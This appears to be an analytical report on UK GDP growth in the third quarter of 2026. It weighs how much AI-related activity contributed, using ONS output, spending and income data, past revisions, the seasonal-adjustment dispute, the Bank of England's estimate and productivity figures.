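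Allas concluded that it would be premature to call AI a major driver of the recovery. The small size of the "probably" category supports this. It made up 2.6% of non-housing investment in 2025, or less than 0.5% of GDP. Growing at 13.7% a year, it would add less than 0.07 percentage points to annual GDP growth. If it doubled in a year, it would add about 0.1 points a quarter, before subtracting imports. However, the data stop before the hardware surge of 2026, and the fastest-growing part of the "possibly" category was non-residential buildings in computing and data services, which may include data centres.

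### Why imported servers add little to GDP

Even a boom in AI equipment might barely raise UK GDP, because the country imports most of its advanced computer hardware. Suppose a company buys £1 billion of servers from abroad and pays British firms £50 million to install them and £150 million to extend the building that houses them. Investment rises by £1.2 billion, but imports are subtracted in calculating GDP, so GDP rises by only about £200 million.

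| £ million | Investment | Imports | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | +1,000 | +1,000 | 0 |
| Installation | +50 | 0 | +50 |
| Building work | +150 | 0 | +150 |
| **Total** | **+1,200** | **+1,000** | **+200** |

Fixed investment rises by £1.2 billion, but GDP rises by only £200 million. The increase in GDP would be even smaller if the builders used imported steel or cooling equipment. Using the investment figure alone would greatly overstate how much AI had added to the economy.

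The import and investment entries cancel exactly only if the ONS records both in the same quarter. Customs records may show the servers' arrival promptly, while the company that bought them is slow to return its investment survey. The early data then subtract the import without adding the investment, so measured spending is too low until the company replies. The bias adjustment is meant to correct for gaps like this.

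Import data for 2026 are consistent with a rise in computer purchases, but other explanations fit them better. The volume of goods imports rose by 1.6% in the third quarter, mainly because of machinery and transport equipment, and chemicals. The quarterly bill for goods imports is about £164 billion, so the increase was worth about £2.6 billion. That is slightly more than the rise in fixed investment, so almost all the extra equipment may have come from abroad.

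Machinery and transport imports from outside the EU rose by £0.3 billion in June, which the ONS linked to office machinery from Mexico. Office machinery includes computers, and Mexico is a major assembler of servers, so this may well have been AI hardware. But June was in the second quarter. In July, the first month of the third quarter, these imports rose by a record amount. They fell by £1.2 billion in August, which the ONS attributed to fewer aircraft arriving from the United States and fewer ships from China, so deliveries of aircraft and ships had probably raised the July figure. Those deliveries would also help explain the rise in investment in transport equipment, and like imported servers, they have little effect on GDP.

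### Who bought the extra computing services?

The spending data also offer a check on the growth in computer programming, which contributed an estimated 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points to GDP growth on the output side. If that growth was real, someone must have bought the extra services. Sales to customers abroad would appear as exports, and sales to UK businesses of software they will use for years would appear as investment. Services that UK businesses use up at once, such as a month's access to an AI model, would appear in the spending measure only through what those businesses go on to sell.

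None of these shows up clearly in the data. Services exports rose by 1.1%, but the ONS attributed the increase mainly to financial and "other business" services. Total business investment added only about 0.04 percentage points to growth. Under the third possibility, customers' costs would have risen along with sellers' sales, but the ONS can't yet measure those costs.

This is only a weak reason to doubt the output figures. About half of the services trade data are still forecasts, and figures for software investment are prone to revision. The spending data are too poor to confirm or rule out a contribution of 0.15 points.

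### From an announced sum to recorded spending

Announcements of data centres make AI investment look larger than it does in the national accounts. Companies tend to announce a single sum that covers several years and several kinds of spending. Only some of that spending counts as investment, and even less adds to UK GDP. For example, suppose a company announces that it will "invest £5 billion" in a data centre in the north of England.

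| Part of the announced sum | £ billion | When the ONS counts it | Where it appears | Direct addition to UK GDP (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.2 | At purchase, but only the legal and other fees | Fixed investment (fees only) | Almost none |
| Building, cooling and power supply | 1.3 | As the work is done, over two years | Fixed investment, with £0.3 billion of equipment also in imports | 1.0 |
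| Servers | 2.4 | When the company takes ownership | Fixed investment and imports | 0 |
| Installation | 0.1 | As the work is done | Fixed investment | 0.1 |
| Ten years of running costs | 1.0 | Year by year after opening | Wages, and purchases of electricity and maintenance | Depends on what the data centre sells |

Buying land adds almost nothing to GDP because the land already existed and only changes hands. The construction work does add to GDP, but its £1.0 billion value is spread over eight quarters. That is £125 million a quarter, or less than 0.02% of quarterly GDP.

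The project adds 0.02 points to GDP growth only in the quarter when building starts. It adds nothing to growth in the following quarters, because the builders do the same amount of work in each, and it subtracts 0.02 points when they finish. About ten projects of this size would have to start in the same quarter to add 0.2 points.

By contrast, the servers would add a lot to investment but almost nothing to GDP. If all £2.4 billion of them arrived in one quarter, the UK's fixed investment would rise by 1.7%, as much as it grew in the third quarter of 2026. GDP would rise by only £0.1 billion, from the installation work. The company would also have to replace the servers after some years, and the ONS would count the replacements as investment too.

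Once the data centre opens, its main effect on GDP comes from selling computing power abroad or replacing imports of it, minus the cost of electricity and other inputs.

Total new construction work fell by 1.6% in the third quarter, so there is no sign of a building surge large enough to matter for GDP growth. Data centre building may still have grown, but not by enough to offset the fall in housebuilding.

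### The income measure

GDP measured by income rose by 1.4% before adjustment for inflation. Employees' pay rose by 1.3%, with wages and salaries up 1.1% and employers' social contributions up 2.4%. Company profits rose by 2.2%, mainly outside the financial sector, while taxes minus subsidies fell by 2.6%, largely because of VAT. As with spending, the ONS adjusted the income data to match the output measure. Its alignment adjustment to profits rose from £0.3 billion in the second quarter to £2.9 billion in the third. Without that increase, the income data would have shown growth of 0.3% to 0.4% after inflation instead of 0.7%, much like the unadjusted spending data. This doesn't mean that 0.7% is too high, since profits are the least reliable part of the income measure. Profit figures come from HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, about two years late. A company whose accounting year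 began in July 2026 has until the end of June 2028 to file its tax return, which gives a single profit figure that the ONS has to divide between quarters. Until it has the returns, the ONS estimates profits from other sources, so it may be the second half of 2028 before tax records show whether companies that sell AI, or companies that use it, made more money in the third quarter of 2026.

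## Evidence from past revisions: how firm the 0.7% is

Since 2000, the ONS has revised its first estimates of quarterly growth by an average of 0.27 percentage points, up or down. A downward revision of that size would still leave growth of about 0.4% in the third quarter of 2026. But it would be larger than the 0.13 to 0.18 points that the whole computer programming industry probably contributed to growth.

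### Why first estimates change

The first estimate begins a process that takes about three years, as Walton and Dey-Chowdhury (2026) of the ONS explain in *Managing the trade-off between timeliness and accuracy in producing our best estimates*. Six weeks after a quarter ends, the ONS relies heavily on quick surveys, such as the Monthly Business Survey of more than 34,000 businesses. It estimates the sales of businesses that have not replied and replaces those estimates as late returns arrive. It adds VAT data about six months after the quarter ends.

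The most thorough check is the annual reconciliation of supply and use, when the ONS compares sales with purchases across 112 industries and 112 products. For example, if IT firms report selling £60 billion of programming services in the UK but their customers record buying only £55 billion, at least one figure is wrong and statisticians have to work out which. At this stage the ONS also replaces its assumption about bought-in inputs. When it did so for 2022, it found that inputs had grown more slowly than assumed and raised its estimate of GDP growth.

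In its 2026 update, the ONS reconciled its 2024 figures for the first time. It raised its estimate of growth in 2024 from 1.0% to 1.1%, but its estimates for each quarter stayed the same to one decimal place. It also raised its estimate of services' share of the economy from 80.4% to 81.2%, mainly because of information and communication, and administrative and support services. Those two subsectors also led growth in the third quarter of 2026, so estimates of their contributions may change even if the estimate of GDP growth does not.

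### The record since 2000

The ONS puts the average revision over three years at +0.08 points. Upward and downward revisions partly cancel out in that average. For example, revisions of +0.4 and −0.2 average +0.1, although their average size is 0.3. The 0.27 figure is an average of sizes, ignoring direction. The ONS has given values between 0.24 and 0.28 for this figure in its 2026 releases, so the second decimal place means little.

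Walton and Dey-Chowdhury report no statistically significant tendency for first estimates since 2000 to be too high or too low, so 0.7% is a fair central estimate. However, their finding is an average across strong and weak quarters, and unusually strong first estimates could still tend to be revised down.

The 0.27 also combines calm periods with crises. Walton and Dey-Chowdhury put the average size of revisions at 0.5 points during the financial crisis, the pandemic and the recoveries from them, and at 0.2 points the rest of the time. The third quarter of 2026 was not part of a recession or recovery, so 0.2 is the better guide. It may be slightly too low, because energy costs were rising in 2026, as they were when the ONS misjudged inputs in 2022.

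Neither figure is a confidence interval. A 95% interval should contain the final figure about 19 times out of 20, while revisions are often larger than their average size. If revisions follow a bell curve centred on zero, about four in ten are larger than the average. The standard deviation is then about 1.25 times the average size, and a 95% range extends about two standard deviations either way:

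| Average size of revision (points) | Standard deviation | 95% range around 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (normal times) | 0.25 | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| 0.27 (all periods since 2000) | 0.34 | 0.0% to 1.4% |

On the first row's assumptions, there is about a one in five chance that final growth will be 0.5% or less, and very little chance that GDP fell. These ranges are rough, because crises produce extreme revisions more often than a bell curve implies. Walton and Dey-Chowdhury also warn that past revisions are a poor guide to future ones because the ONS keeps changing its methods and data.

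How a revision would change AI's estimated contribution depends on which industries the ONS revises. Suppose it cuts GDP growth to 0.5% because leasing and accountancy did worse than first estimated. Computer programming would still have contributed 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points, but its share of growth would rise from about 19–26% to about 26–36%. If the whole 0.2-point cut came from computer programming instead, that industry's contribution would disappear.

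### Estimates since the start of 2025

The table shows the ONS's successive published estimates of each quarter's growth on the previous quarter, in per cent.

| Quarter | First estimate | March 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 | Total revision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
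| Q4 2025 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Q1 2026 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Q2 2026 | 0.4 | – | – | – | 0.5 | +0.1 |

The average size of these revisions is just over 0.1 percentage points, but none of the quarters has yet been through the annual reconciliation. The ONS has already revised growth in the second quarter of 2025 down to zero. It made the last cut, from 0.2%, in its release of 30 September 2026, when it updated its seasonal models and industry weights as well as its survey and VAT data.

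That release only slightly raised the ONS's estimate of GDP growth between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, from 1.9% to 2.0%. It mainly moved estimated growth from one quarter to another, so growth over several quarters is a firmer basis for judging AI's contribution than growth in any one quarter.

The growth estimate for the third quarter of 2026 faces another change because the ONS still bases it on the output measure. In September 2026 the ONS switched the third and fourth quarters of 2025 to an average of the output, spending and income measures, and on the same timetable it would switch the third quarter of 2026 in September 2027. Without the increase in alignment adjustments, the spending and income data showed growth of only 0.3% to 0.4%, and averaging them with the 0.7% gives about 0.5%. Better data will arrive before the switch, so the 0.5% is not a forecast, but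 it is a reason to think a downward revision somewhat more likely than an upward one.

### "Fastest since early 2024"

The latest figure matches the 0.7% growth of the first quarter of 2024 to one decimal place, as EconoTimes' *UK GDP Grows 0.7% in Q3 as Services Outpace Construction* (2026) noted. The claim that no quarter in between grew as fast depends on a revision in May 2026, when the ONS cut its estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2025 from 0.7% to 0.6%.

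The real difference between 0.6% and 0.7% may be less than a tenth of a percentage point, because growth of 0.64% rounds to 0.6% and growth of 0.66% rounds to 0.7%. If the ONS revises third-quarter growth down to 0.6%, it will only match growth in the first quarter of 2026.

The British Chambers of Commerce's remark that growth was at least 0.5% in three consecutive quarters is just as vulnerable to revision. Until 30 September, the ONS put second-quarter growth at 0.4%, which would have made the remark wrong.

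### Growth within the quarter

Quarterly growth compares average output in July to September with average output in April to June, so it depends on how high output already was in June as well as on growth in the following months. The monthly growth rates of 0.4% in July, zero in August and 0.2% in September therefore need not add up to the quarterly figure of 0.7%, and their sum is 0.6%.

The published rates make it possible to work out roughly where June stood. If average monthly output in the second quarter is 100, the third quarter must average 100.7:

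| Month | Growth on previous month (%) | Level of output (Q2 average = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| June | – | 100.23 |
| July | 0.4 | 100.63 |
| August | 0.0 | 100.63 |
| September | 0.2 | 100.83 |
| **Q3 average** | | **100.70** |

Output in June was already about 0.2% above the second-quarter average. If it had stayed at that level through September, the ONS would still have reported quarterly growth of about 0.2%. The other 0.5 points came mostly from July, because a rise in July lifts output in all three months of the quarter, while a rise in September lifts only the last.

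This is why new data for one quarter can change estimated growth in the next. Suppose late returns raise the estimate of June's output by 0.3% and leave the estimates for July, August and September unchanged. Average output in the second quarter then rises by 0.1%, and third-quarter growth falls from 0.7% to 0.6%.

The strong quarter was visible before September's data arrived. Salvador (2026) reported in *UK economy grows 0.1% in August, beating forecasts of a fall* that output in June to August was 0.7% higher than in the previous three months. The ONS has since revised August's growth from 0.1% to zero.

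On 3 December, the latest monthly GDP figure from the ONS was for September, according to Financial News' *What UK monthly GDP shows by sector as three-month growth reaches 0.7%* (2026). If output stays at its September level from October to December, fourth-quarter growth will be about 0.1%.

### The dispute over seasonal adjustment

Since 2022, UK growth has tended to be strong at the start of the year and weak in the second half, so some economists suspect that seasonal adjustment is no longer working properly. The table shows average growth, in per cent, for each quarter of the year from 2022 to 2025. The *Compliance review of Treatment of Seasonality in Quarterly GDP statistics* (2026), by the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), gives the averages in the first row, which are based on first estimates. The second row shows averages calculated from the ONS's latest growth rates.

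| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 0.6 | 0.3 | about 0 | −0.1 |
| Latest estimates | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The pattern has largely survived revision, so incomplete early data cannot be the main cause.

In Cyprus Mail's *UK economic growth shows repeated seasonal slump for fourth year* (2026), Matt Swannell of the EY ITEM Club, a forecasting group, said that one-off events could not fully explain the pattern, which other major economies do not share. He suggested that the adjustment might not reflect how behaviour has changed since the pandemic. James Smith of the Dutch bank ING suspected that the data do not properly allow for businesses now raising prices mostly in the first half of the year.

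The ONS replied that one-off events had made the first half of recent years look strong. In early 2025, for example, exporters rushed goods to the United States before new tariffs. OSR adds that people brought forward activity before changes in stamp duty, the tax on buying property.

Unadjusted GDP now falls less after Christmas than it did before the pandemic. It fell by an average of 3.4% in the first quarters of the two years before the pandemic, but by only 0.9% in those of the two most recent years for which the ONS gives the comparison. Average seasonally adjusted growth in the same quarters rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the adjustment removed about 85% of the change. The dispute is about whether the remaining 0.4 percentage points are real growth or a seasonal shift that the ONS has not yet adjusted for.

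OSR concluded in March 2026 that the ONS follows international best practice and that current tests find no significant seasonal pattern in its adjusted GDP figures. It also pointed to S&P Global's surveys of purchasing managers, which show similar strength early in the year. That supports the ONS, although S&P Global also seasonally adjusts its surveys and could be leaving a seasonal pattern in them too.

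The test results are weaker evidence than they seem. The ONS intervenes only if two separate tests both find a pattern that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. For the five years to the end of 2025, those probabilities were 24% and 74%. But US Census Bureau guidelines recommend at least 15 years of quarterly data. Paul Smith of the University of Southampton, who wrote a commentary for the ONS, warns that tests over short periods are likely to mislead. OSR says that standard methods need at least three years, and usually five, to detect a new pattern.

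*ONS's approach to seasonal adjustment*, part of the same OSR review, also found that staff shortages had led the ONS to suspend some annual reviews of its seasonal models. The central team had only five people in April 2025, but 12 by February 2026. In September 2025 the ONS corrected an error in its seasonal adjustment of retail sales, which it said had only a minor effect on GDP. It also found that its figures for government education peaked every third quarter because it had not been seasonally adjusting them. This overstated third-quarter figures, the opposite of the pattern in GDP.

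OSR recommended an external review, more openness about uncertainty and better staffing. The ONS accepted all three and promised to publish unadjusted data regularly so that outsiders can try their own methods.

James Rossiter of the investment bank TD Securities adjusted the published figures a second time and estimated that growth was about 0.25 percentage points too high in the first quarter of 2026 and too low in later quarters, according to TMGM's *United Kingdom*, a broker's market note. In its *UK GDP Review*, Continuum Economics also attributed some of the strength in early 2026 to poor adjustment, and thought that strength was more likely to be an aberration than a better trend. Growth of 0.5% and 0.7% in the next two quarters suggests it was wrong to expect an aberration.

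The strong third quarter does not settle the dispute, because real growth can outweigh a false seasonal pattern. But if the critics are right, 0.7% is probably too low. Quarterly growth averaged just under 0.3% from 2022 to 2025, with third quarters about 0.2 percentage points below that and first quarters about 0.3 above. If faulty adjustment caused all of both gaps, growth in the first three quarters of 2026 was roughly 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.9%, instead of 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.7%. The third quarter would then be the fastest since the end of 2021.

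This is an upper estimate, since some of the one-off events were real and the ONS may already have corrected part of the problem. It would further weaken the case that AI explains the pace of third-quarter growth, since computer programming grew steadily all year.

### What the December estimate can settle

The revised estimate due on 22 December will probably leave GDP growth at or close to 0.7%. For the six quarters from the start of 2025, the second estimate differed from the first only once, when the ONS raised growth in the second quarter of 2026 by 0.1 points. But a cut of even 0.1 points would make the "fastest since early 2024" claim untrue.

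The components may change much more than the total. In June 2026 the ONS kept first-quarter GDP growth at 0.6%, but changed a 0.6% fall in fixed investment to a 0.4% rise and raised growth in government consumption from 0.4% to 1.3%. Many replies to the investment survey were missing in November, so the December estimate could substantially change the evidence on AI investment.

If the ONS keeps to its recent timetable, it will also start using VAT data for the second quarter in December. Those data could change third-quarter growth by changing the second-quarter level of GDP from which it is measured. VAT data for the third quarter will come later, and the first estimate will not be three years old until November 2029.

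The December release will not show how much AI companies spent on computing power and other inputs. Walton and Dey-Chowdhury say the ONS is investigating whether VAT records of businesses' purchases, excluding lasting assets, could be used to estimate inputs within three months of a quarter's end. If so, the ONS could correct its assumptions nearly two years sooner when the economy changes suddenly.

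## The Bank of England's estimate of AI's share of growth

The ONS gave no figure for AI's part in third-quarter growth, but a week earlier the Bank of England had published one for the year so far. In its *Monetary Policy Report* of 5 November 2026, the Bank estimated that new AI-related activity accounted for just under a fifth of UK growth in that period, according to *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), a commentary from a technology advisory firm. *The Central Bank Measured Me And Found Me Underwhelming* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written in the voice of an AI model, gives the same figure and adds that the Bank first allowed for the longer-run expansion of technology activity. Both accounts are second-hand and link to the same news story about the Bank's report, so their agreement is only modest confirmation.

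Heaton traces the figure to Box C of the report, in which the Bank discussed why the economy had held up better than it expected.

### A fifth of how much?

UK GDP grew by 0.6% in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.5% in the second, or 1.1% over the half-year. AI's estimated share of just under a fifth is about 0.2 percentage points, or 0.1 points a quarter. Quarterly GDP is about £711 billion, so 0.2% of it is roughly £1.4 billion.

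The Bank also had monthly GDP figures up to August. If its estimate includes those months too, it covers growth of about 1.6%, of which AI-related activity contributed about 0.3 percentage points.

The estimate came out before the third-quarter figures, so it doesn't measure AI's share of the 0.7% growth. If the estimated share of just under a fifth applied to that quarter, AI-related activity would have added about 0.13 percentage points. If it instead added 0.1 points, as in each of the first two quarters, its share would be a seventh, because leasing, employment agencies and other industries raised total growth.

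Perspective Economics put the value added of the UK's AI companies at £11.8 billion in 2024, about 0.4% of GDP. For these companies to account for the Bank's estimate of 0.2 points in six months, they would have had to grow by half their 2024 size in that time. Their value added rose by about as much, £6 billion, in the whole of 2024, and some of that came from counting more companies. Growth that fast could have happened in the boom of 2026, especially if the companies had also grown quickly in 2025. But the estimate would be easier to explain if the Bank counted ordinary IT consultancies that install AI as well as specialist AI companies.

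### How the choice of industries and trend affects the result

Neither Heaton nor Hermes specifies the industries the Bank counted, the trend it subtracted or the exact months it covered, all of which affect the estimate.

Official data do not list AI as a separate industry, so an estimate of its share of growth has to start from broader industries. Bank Underground's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), a post on the Bank's staff blog, divides the AI supply chain into hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run) and applications. It finds that UK activity is concentrated in cloud computing and applications. Cloud computing falls under data processing and hosting, while AI applications fall under software development, which is part of the computer programming industry. Counting only computer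 programming would therefore miss much of the cloud business, but adding data processing and hosting would also include companies that host ordinary websites. The post is about productivity, and the Bank may have used different industries for its estimate of AI's share of growth.

Software and IT services were growing long before the AI boom, so their growth in 2026 should not all be credited to AI. The calculation therefore subtracts each industry's trend growth. If an industry normally grows by 1% a quarter but grows by 4% in this one, the calculation counts only the extra 3 percentage points.

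The ONS's growth rates for computer programming show how much an estimate of AI's contribution depends on the trend. The industry grew by 3.8% in the first quarter and 3.7% in the second, or 7.6% over the half-year. The table assumes that the industry makes up 3% to 4% of GDP and treats all its growth above the trend as AI-related. It illustrates the method with one industry and does not reproduce the Bank's calculation.

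| Assumed trend growth per quarter (%) | Growth above trend over the half-year (%) | Contribution to GDP growth (percentage points) | Share of the 1.1% growth in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 0.23–0.31 | 21–28% |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 0.20–0.27 | 18–24% |
| 1.0 | 5.6 | 0.17–0.23 | 15–20% |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.14–0.18 | 13–17% |
| 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.11–0.14 | 10–13% |

Each extra half a percentage point of trend growth lowers AI's share by three or four percentage points. The Bank's estimate of just under a fifth fits trend growth of between 0.5% and a little over 1% a quarter, depending on the industry's weight. That seems reasonable for a technology industry, so the estimate is at least consistent with the ONS's data. But a trend taken from years when companies were rushing to move online would be steeper, and could cut the share to a tenth.

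Even with the right trend, the estimate can be too high or too low. A large government IT contract or a recovery in ordinary software spending would also push growth above trend, and the excess would be counted as AI growth. If customers pay for AI by cancelling older software, the industry's total growth understates how fast its AI business is growing. The trend also includes any AI growth already under way before 2026, so the estimate covers only the acceleration in AI-related activity. The full contribution of AI companies to growth could therefore be larger than a fifth.

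The figure of a fifth also understates how much AI may help to explain the economy's resilience, the subject of the Bank's box. GDP growth averaged just under 0.3% a quarter from 2022 to 2025, so growth of 1.1% in the first half of 2026 was about 0.5 points higher than usual. A contribution of 0.2 points from AI would be around 40% of that improvement. But growth from 2022 to 2025 was concentrated in the first half of the year, when it averaged about 0.9%. Growth in the first half of 2026 was only 0.2 points above that average, and AI could account for all of that difference.

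### Developing and installing AI

In the passage Heaton quotes, the Bank wrote that the growth seemed to come from the "upstream development and implementation of AI technologies", not from other businesses becoming more productive with AI. "Upstream" refers to the businesses that supply AI.

Suppose an insurer pays a British consultancy £10 million to build an AI system that reads claims. The consultancy's output rises while it does the work, and its programmers' pay and its profits count towards GDP. The insurer has bought a lasting asset, so the same £10 million appears as investment in the spending measure. These effects don't depend on how well the system works. If it later lets the insurer handle more claims with the same staff, the ONS would record that gain from adoption in insurance.

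The Bank's estimate therefore mainly covers sales of AI services and whatever part of AI investment is British work. This agrees with the ONS's evidence from computer programming companies and with the Bank's separate analysis of productivity, which found only a modest effect from AI so far.

Hermes describes the fifth of growth attributed to AI as money spent on chips, servers, licences and integration projects. This overstates the role of equipment, because most of it is imported and imports don't add to GDP. Integration projects are a better explanation for the growth, if people in Britain do the work.

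Before the Bank published its estimate, City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned* reported that leading City economists did not think AI was driving the UK's higher growth. The Bank's figure is consistent with their view. If AI-related activity contributed a fifth of growth, it was an important source, but the other four-fifths came from elsewhere.

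### Bailey's Zurich lecture

In mid-October, Central Banking's *Little evidence of second-round inflation in UK* (2026) reported the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, as saying that the economy was more resilient than expected, amid signs of AI investment. In a lecture at the University of Zurich on 9 November, he said AI investment helped explain why UK activity had held up, and pointed to business services as one example, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). He did not estimate the size of the effect.

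He emphasises investment and the Bank emphasises developing and installing AI, but these can be the same work, as with the insurer's claims system. They differ when companies invest in foreign equipment.

The figures for the first half of the year give Bailey's explanation some support. Business investment grew by about 3.0% in the first quarter and 1.8% in the second, together adding about 0.5 points to GDP growth before subtracting imports. How much of that was for AI is unknown, but data centres alone cannot have contributed 0.2 points. City AM reported that investment in a group of assets that includes data centres and fibre-optic cables was an estimated £5.6 billion in 2025, or £1.4 billion a quarter. That investment would have had to double in six months, using only British labour and materials, to add 0.2% to GDP. Software and consultancy must therefore have contributed much of the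 Bank's 0.2 points. Three days after the lecture, the ONS put third-quarter growth in business investment at only 0.4%, so Bailey's explanation fits the first half of the year better than the third quarter.

Most of the lecture was about the threat that AI poses to financial stability. Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned that investors may have overestimated the value of AI companies. Alencar (2026), in *Bailey warns AI may not ‘live up’ to market expectations*, quotes him as saying that the returns may match expectations but "take longer to be realised than predicted". The phrase in the headline referred to this delay, not to a prediction that AI would fail. He said that electricity had also taken a long time to produce returns. He repeated an earlier warning that investors were pricing every AI company as a future winner,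 citing Netscape, the leading web browser of the 1990s, which lost its market to Microsoft and others.

Alencar reported that the US stock market lost more than £2.4 trillion in value on the Thursday before the lecture, the day the Bank published its report, and recovered slightly on the day of the lecture. Bailey did not say there was a bubble, and called spotting one "an imprecise science".

The warning matters for UK growth because the Bank attributes the gain to building and installing AI, which depends on investors funding AI companies and customers believing the systems will pay off. If both lose confidence, orders can fall within months. The contribution of 0.1 points a quarter came from AI-related activity growing faster than trend, so it would fall to zero if that activity returned to its trend growth rate, even without shrinking. If activity fell back to its old path over two quarters,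 it would subtract about 0.1 points from growth in each. Gains from adoption would be more secure, since a company that has learned to do its work in fewer hours can continue to do so when share prices fall.

### Stronger growth and the rise in interest rates

The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, voted 8 to 1 at its meeting ending on 4 November to raise Bank Rate from 3.75% to 4%. The ninth member wanted to raise it to 4.25%.

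Energy prices were the main reason. The Bank of England reported that consumer price inflation had reached 3.5% in September and expected it to rise to around 5% by the middle of 2027, against a target of 2%. Higher interest rates can't make oil or gas cheaper, but the Committee aims to stop higher energy prices from setting off further increases in wages and other prices. It had so far seen only limited evidence of this.

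In July, the Committee judged that weak activity and a weak jobs market would help contain inflation, because companies would struggle to raise prices and workers would struggle to win large pay rises. By November, activity had been stronger than expected and the jobs market showed signs of stabilising, so the Committee could rely less on weakness to hold prices down. It said that recent activity data had added to the case for a rise in interest rates.

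If AI contributed 0.2 points of growth, it played a small part in this decision. Hermes also reports that the Bank found a more direct effect on prices, because demand for AI-related products such as memory chips had raised the export prices of China and other advanced Asian economies, and therefore the cost of UK imports.

Growth from building AI systems can add to inflation, because the companies that build them compete with other employers for programmers and office space, and their staff spend their wages in the wider economy. If firms in other industries used AI to produce more with the same workers, the economy could meet that extra demand with smaller price rises. Economists call the amount an economy can produce without pushing up inflation its potential supply. Bailey said in *Can AI make Cutlery*, a May speech in Sheffield, that UK potential supply grew by about 2.8% a year between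 1990 and 2006, with productivity contributing 2.4 percentage points.

In Zurich, Bailey described AI as a possible improvement in supply that could raise sustainable growth rates in many economies. The Bank's estimate suggests that in the UK the extra demand for AI work has come first, with only modest productivity gains so far. If so, the AI boom gives the Committee little reason to keep interest rates lower and may give it a slight reason to raise them, though that could change if adoption spreads.

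### Two forecasts for 2026

The Bank has become much more optimistic about growth over the year. In February, it cut its forecast for 2026 from 1.2% to 0.9% (Sledge, 2026, *Bank of England cuts UK growth outlook to 0.9 per cent*). By November, it had raised the forecast to 1.6%.

AI probably explains less than half of that 0.7-point improvement. If AI-related activity adds 0.1 points to growth in every quarter of 2026, it raises GDP by 0.1% in the first quarter, 0.2% in the second, 0.3% in the third and 0.4% in the fourth. The average, 0.25%, is the effect on growth for the year. That is about a third of the improvement, and AI's share is smaller if the Bank had already expected some of that effect in February.

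The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that makes the forecasts for the government's budget, expected growth of only 1.2%. GDP data for the first half of the year were already published, so the forecasts differ mainly over the second half. The table shows roughly what each forecast implied, based on the ONS's current growth rates.

| Forecast for 2026 | Average growth needed in Q3 and Q4 (%) | Growth needed in Q4, given 0.7% in Q3 (%) |
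|---|---|---|
| Bank of England: 1.6% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| OBR: 1.2% | 0.2 | −0.9 |

Rounding in the forecasts and the growth rates could change the last column by a few tenths of a point.

Timing is the most likely reason for the difference. The OBR has to settle most of its economic forecast well before a budget so that the Treasury can plan taxes and spending around it, and the budget was on 28 October. The ONS raised its estimate of second-quarter growth on 30 September, and in October it reported that GDP in June to August was 0.7% higher than in the previous three months. The Bank could use both releases, while the OBR may have had to finish much of its work without them. Different assumptions about energy prices or the effects of the budget could also have contributed. These factors could explain the difference even if the two institutions agreed about AI.

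The third-quarter figures support the Bank's forecast over the OBR's. If output stays at its September level for the rest of the year, GDP will grow by about 1.5% in 2026. GDP would have to fall by almost 1% in the fourth quarter for the OBR's forecast of 1.2% to be right on current data.

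## Evidence from productivity by industry

Selling AI and investing in it can raise GDP because more people do the work. An IT consultancy that hires 10% more programmers and sells 10% more AI systems adds to GDP, but it produces no more per hour worked than before. Gains from using AI, by contrast, should show up as higher labour productivity, or output per hour worked, especially in the industries that use it most. Better management or new machinery can also raise productivity, so a rise does not prove that AI is responsible.

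The ONS (2026) estimated on 17 November that UK output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, because output rose by 2.0% and hours worked fell by 0.5%. Output per worker rose by 2.0%, its strongest growth since early 2018, excluding the pandemic.

| Quarter | Output per hour, growth on quarter (%) | Output per hour, growth on year (%) | Output per worker, growth on quarter (%) | Output per worker, growth on year (%) |
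|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Output per hour grew almost twice as fast as GDP in the third quarter, so total hours worked must have fallen by about 0.6%. That fall accounted for nearly half of the quarter's productivity growth.

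The ONS advises users to look at longer trends, and the table shows why. Output per hour barely changed between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, but its annual growth rate fell from 4.1% to 1.6% because a jump of about 2.5% at the end of 2024 dropped out of the comparison. A jump that large in three months is probably due more to errors in measuring hours than to any change in how people work. Output per worker has been much steadier.

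### A new count of hours

The November release was the first to use a new measure of hours worked as the headline. The old measure relied on the Labour Force Survey, which asks people how long they worked. According to the Bank of England, people on holiday are less likely to respond, and estimating their hours from earlier answers can make the total too high. Survey responses implied that workers were taking less leave than the legal minimum. The new "component approach" starts from usual hours, draws on employers' records as well as the survey, and adjusts explicitly for leave and other absences.

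On the new measure, output per hour is 8.8% above its 2019 average, compared with 3.4% on the old one. Both measures use the same output data, so the whole difference comes from the data on hours worked.

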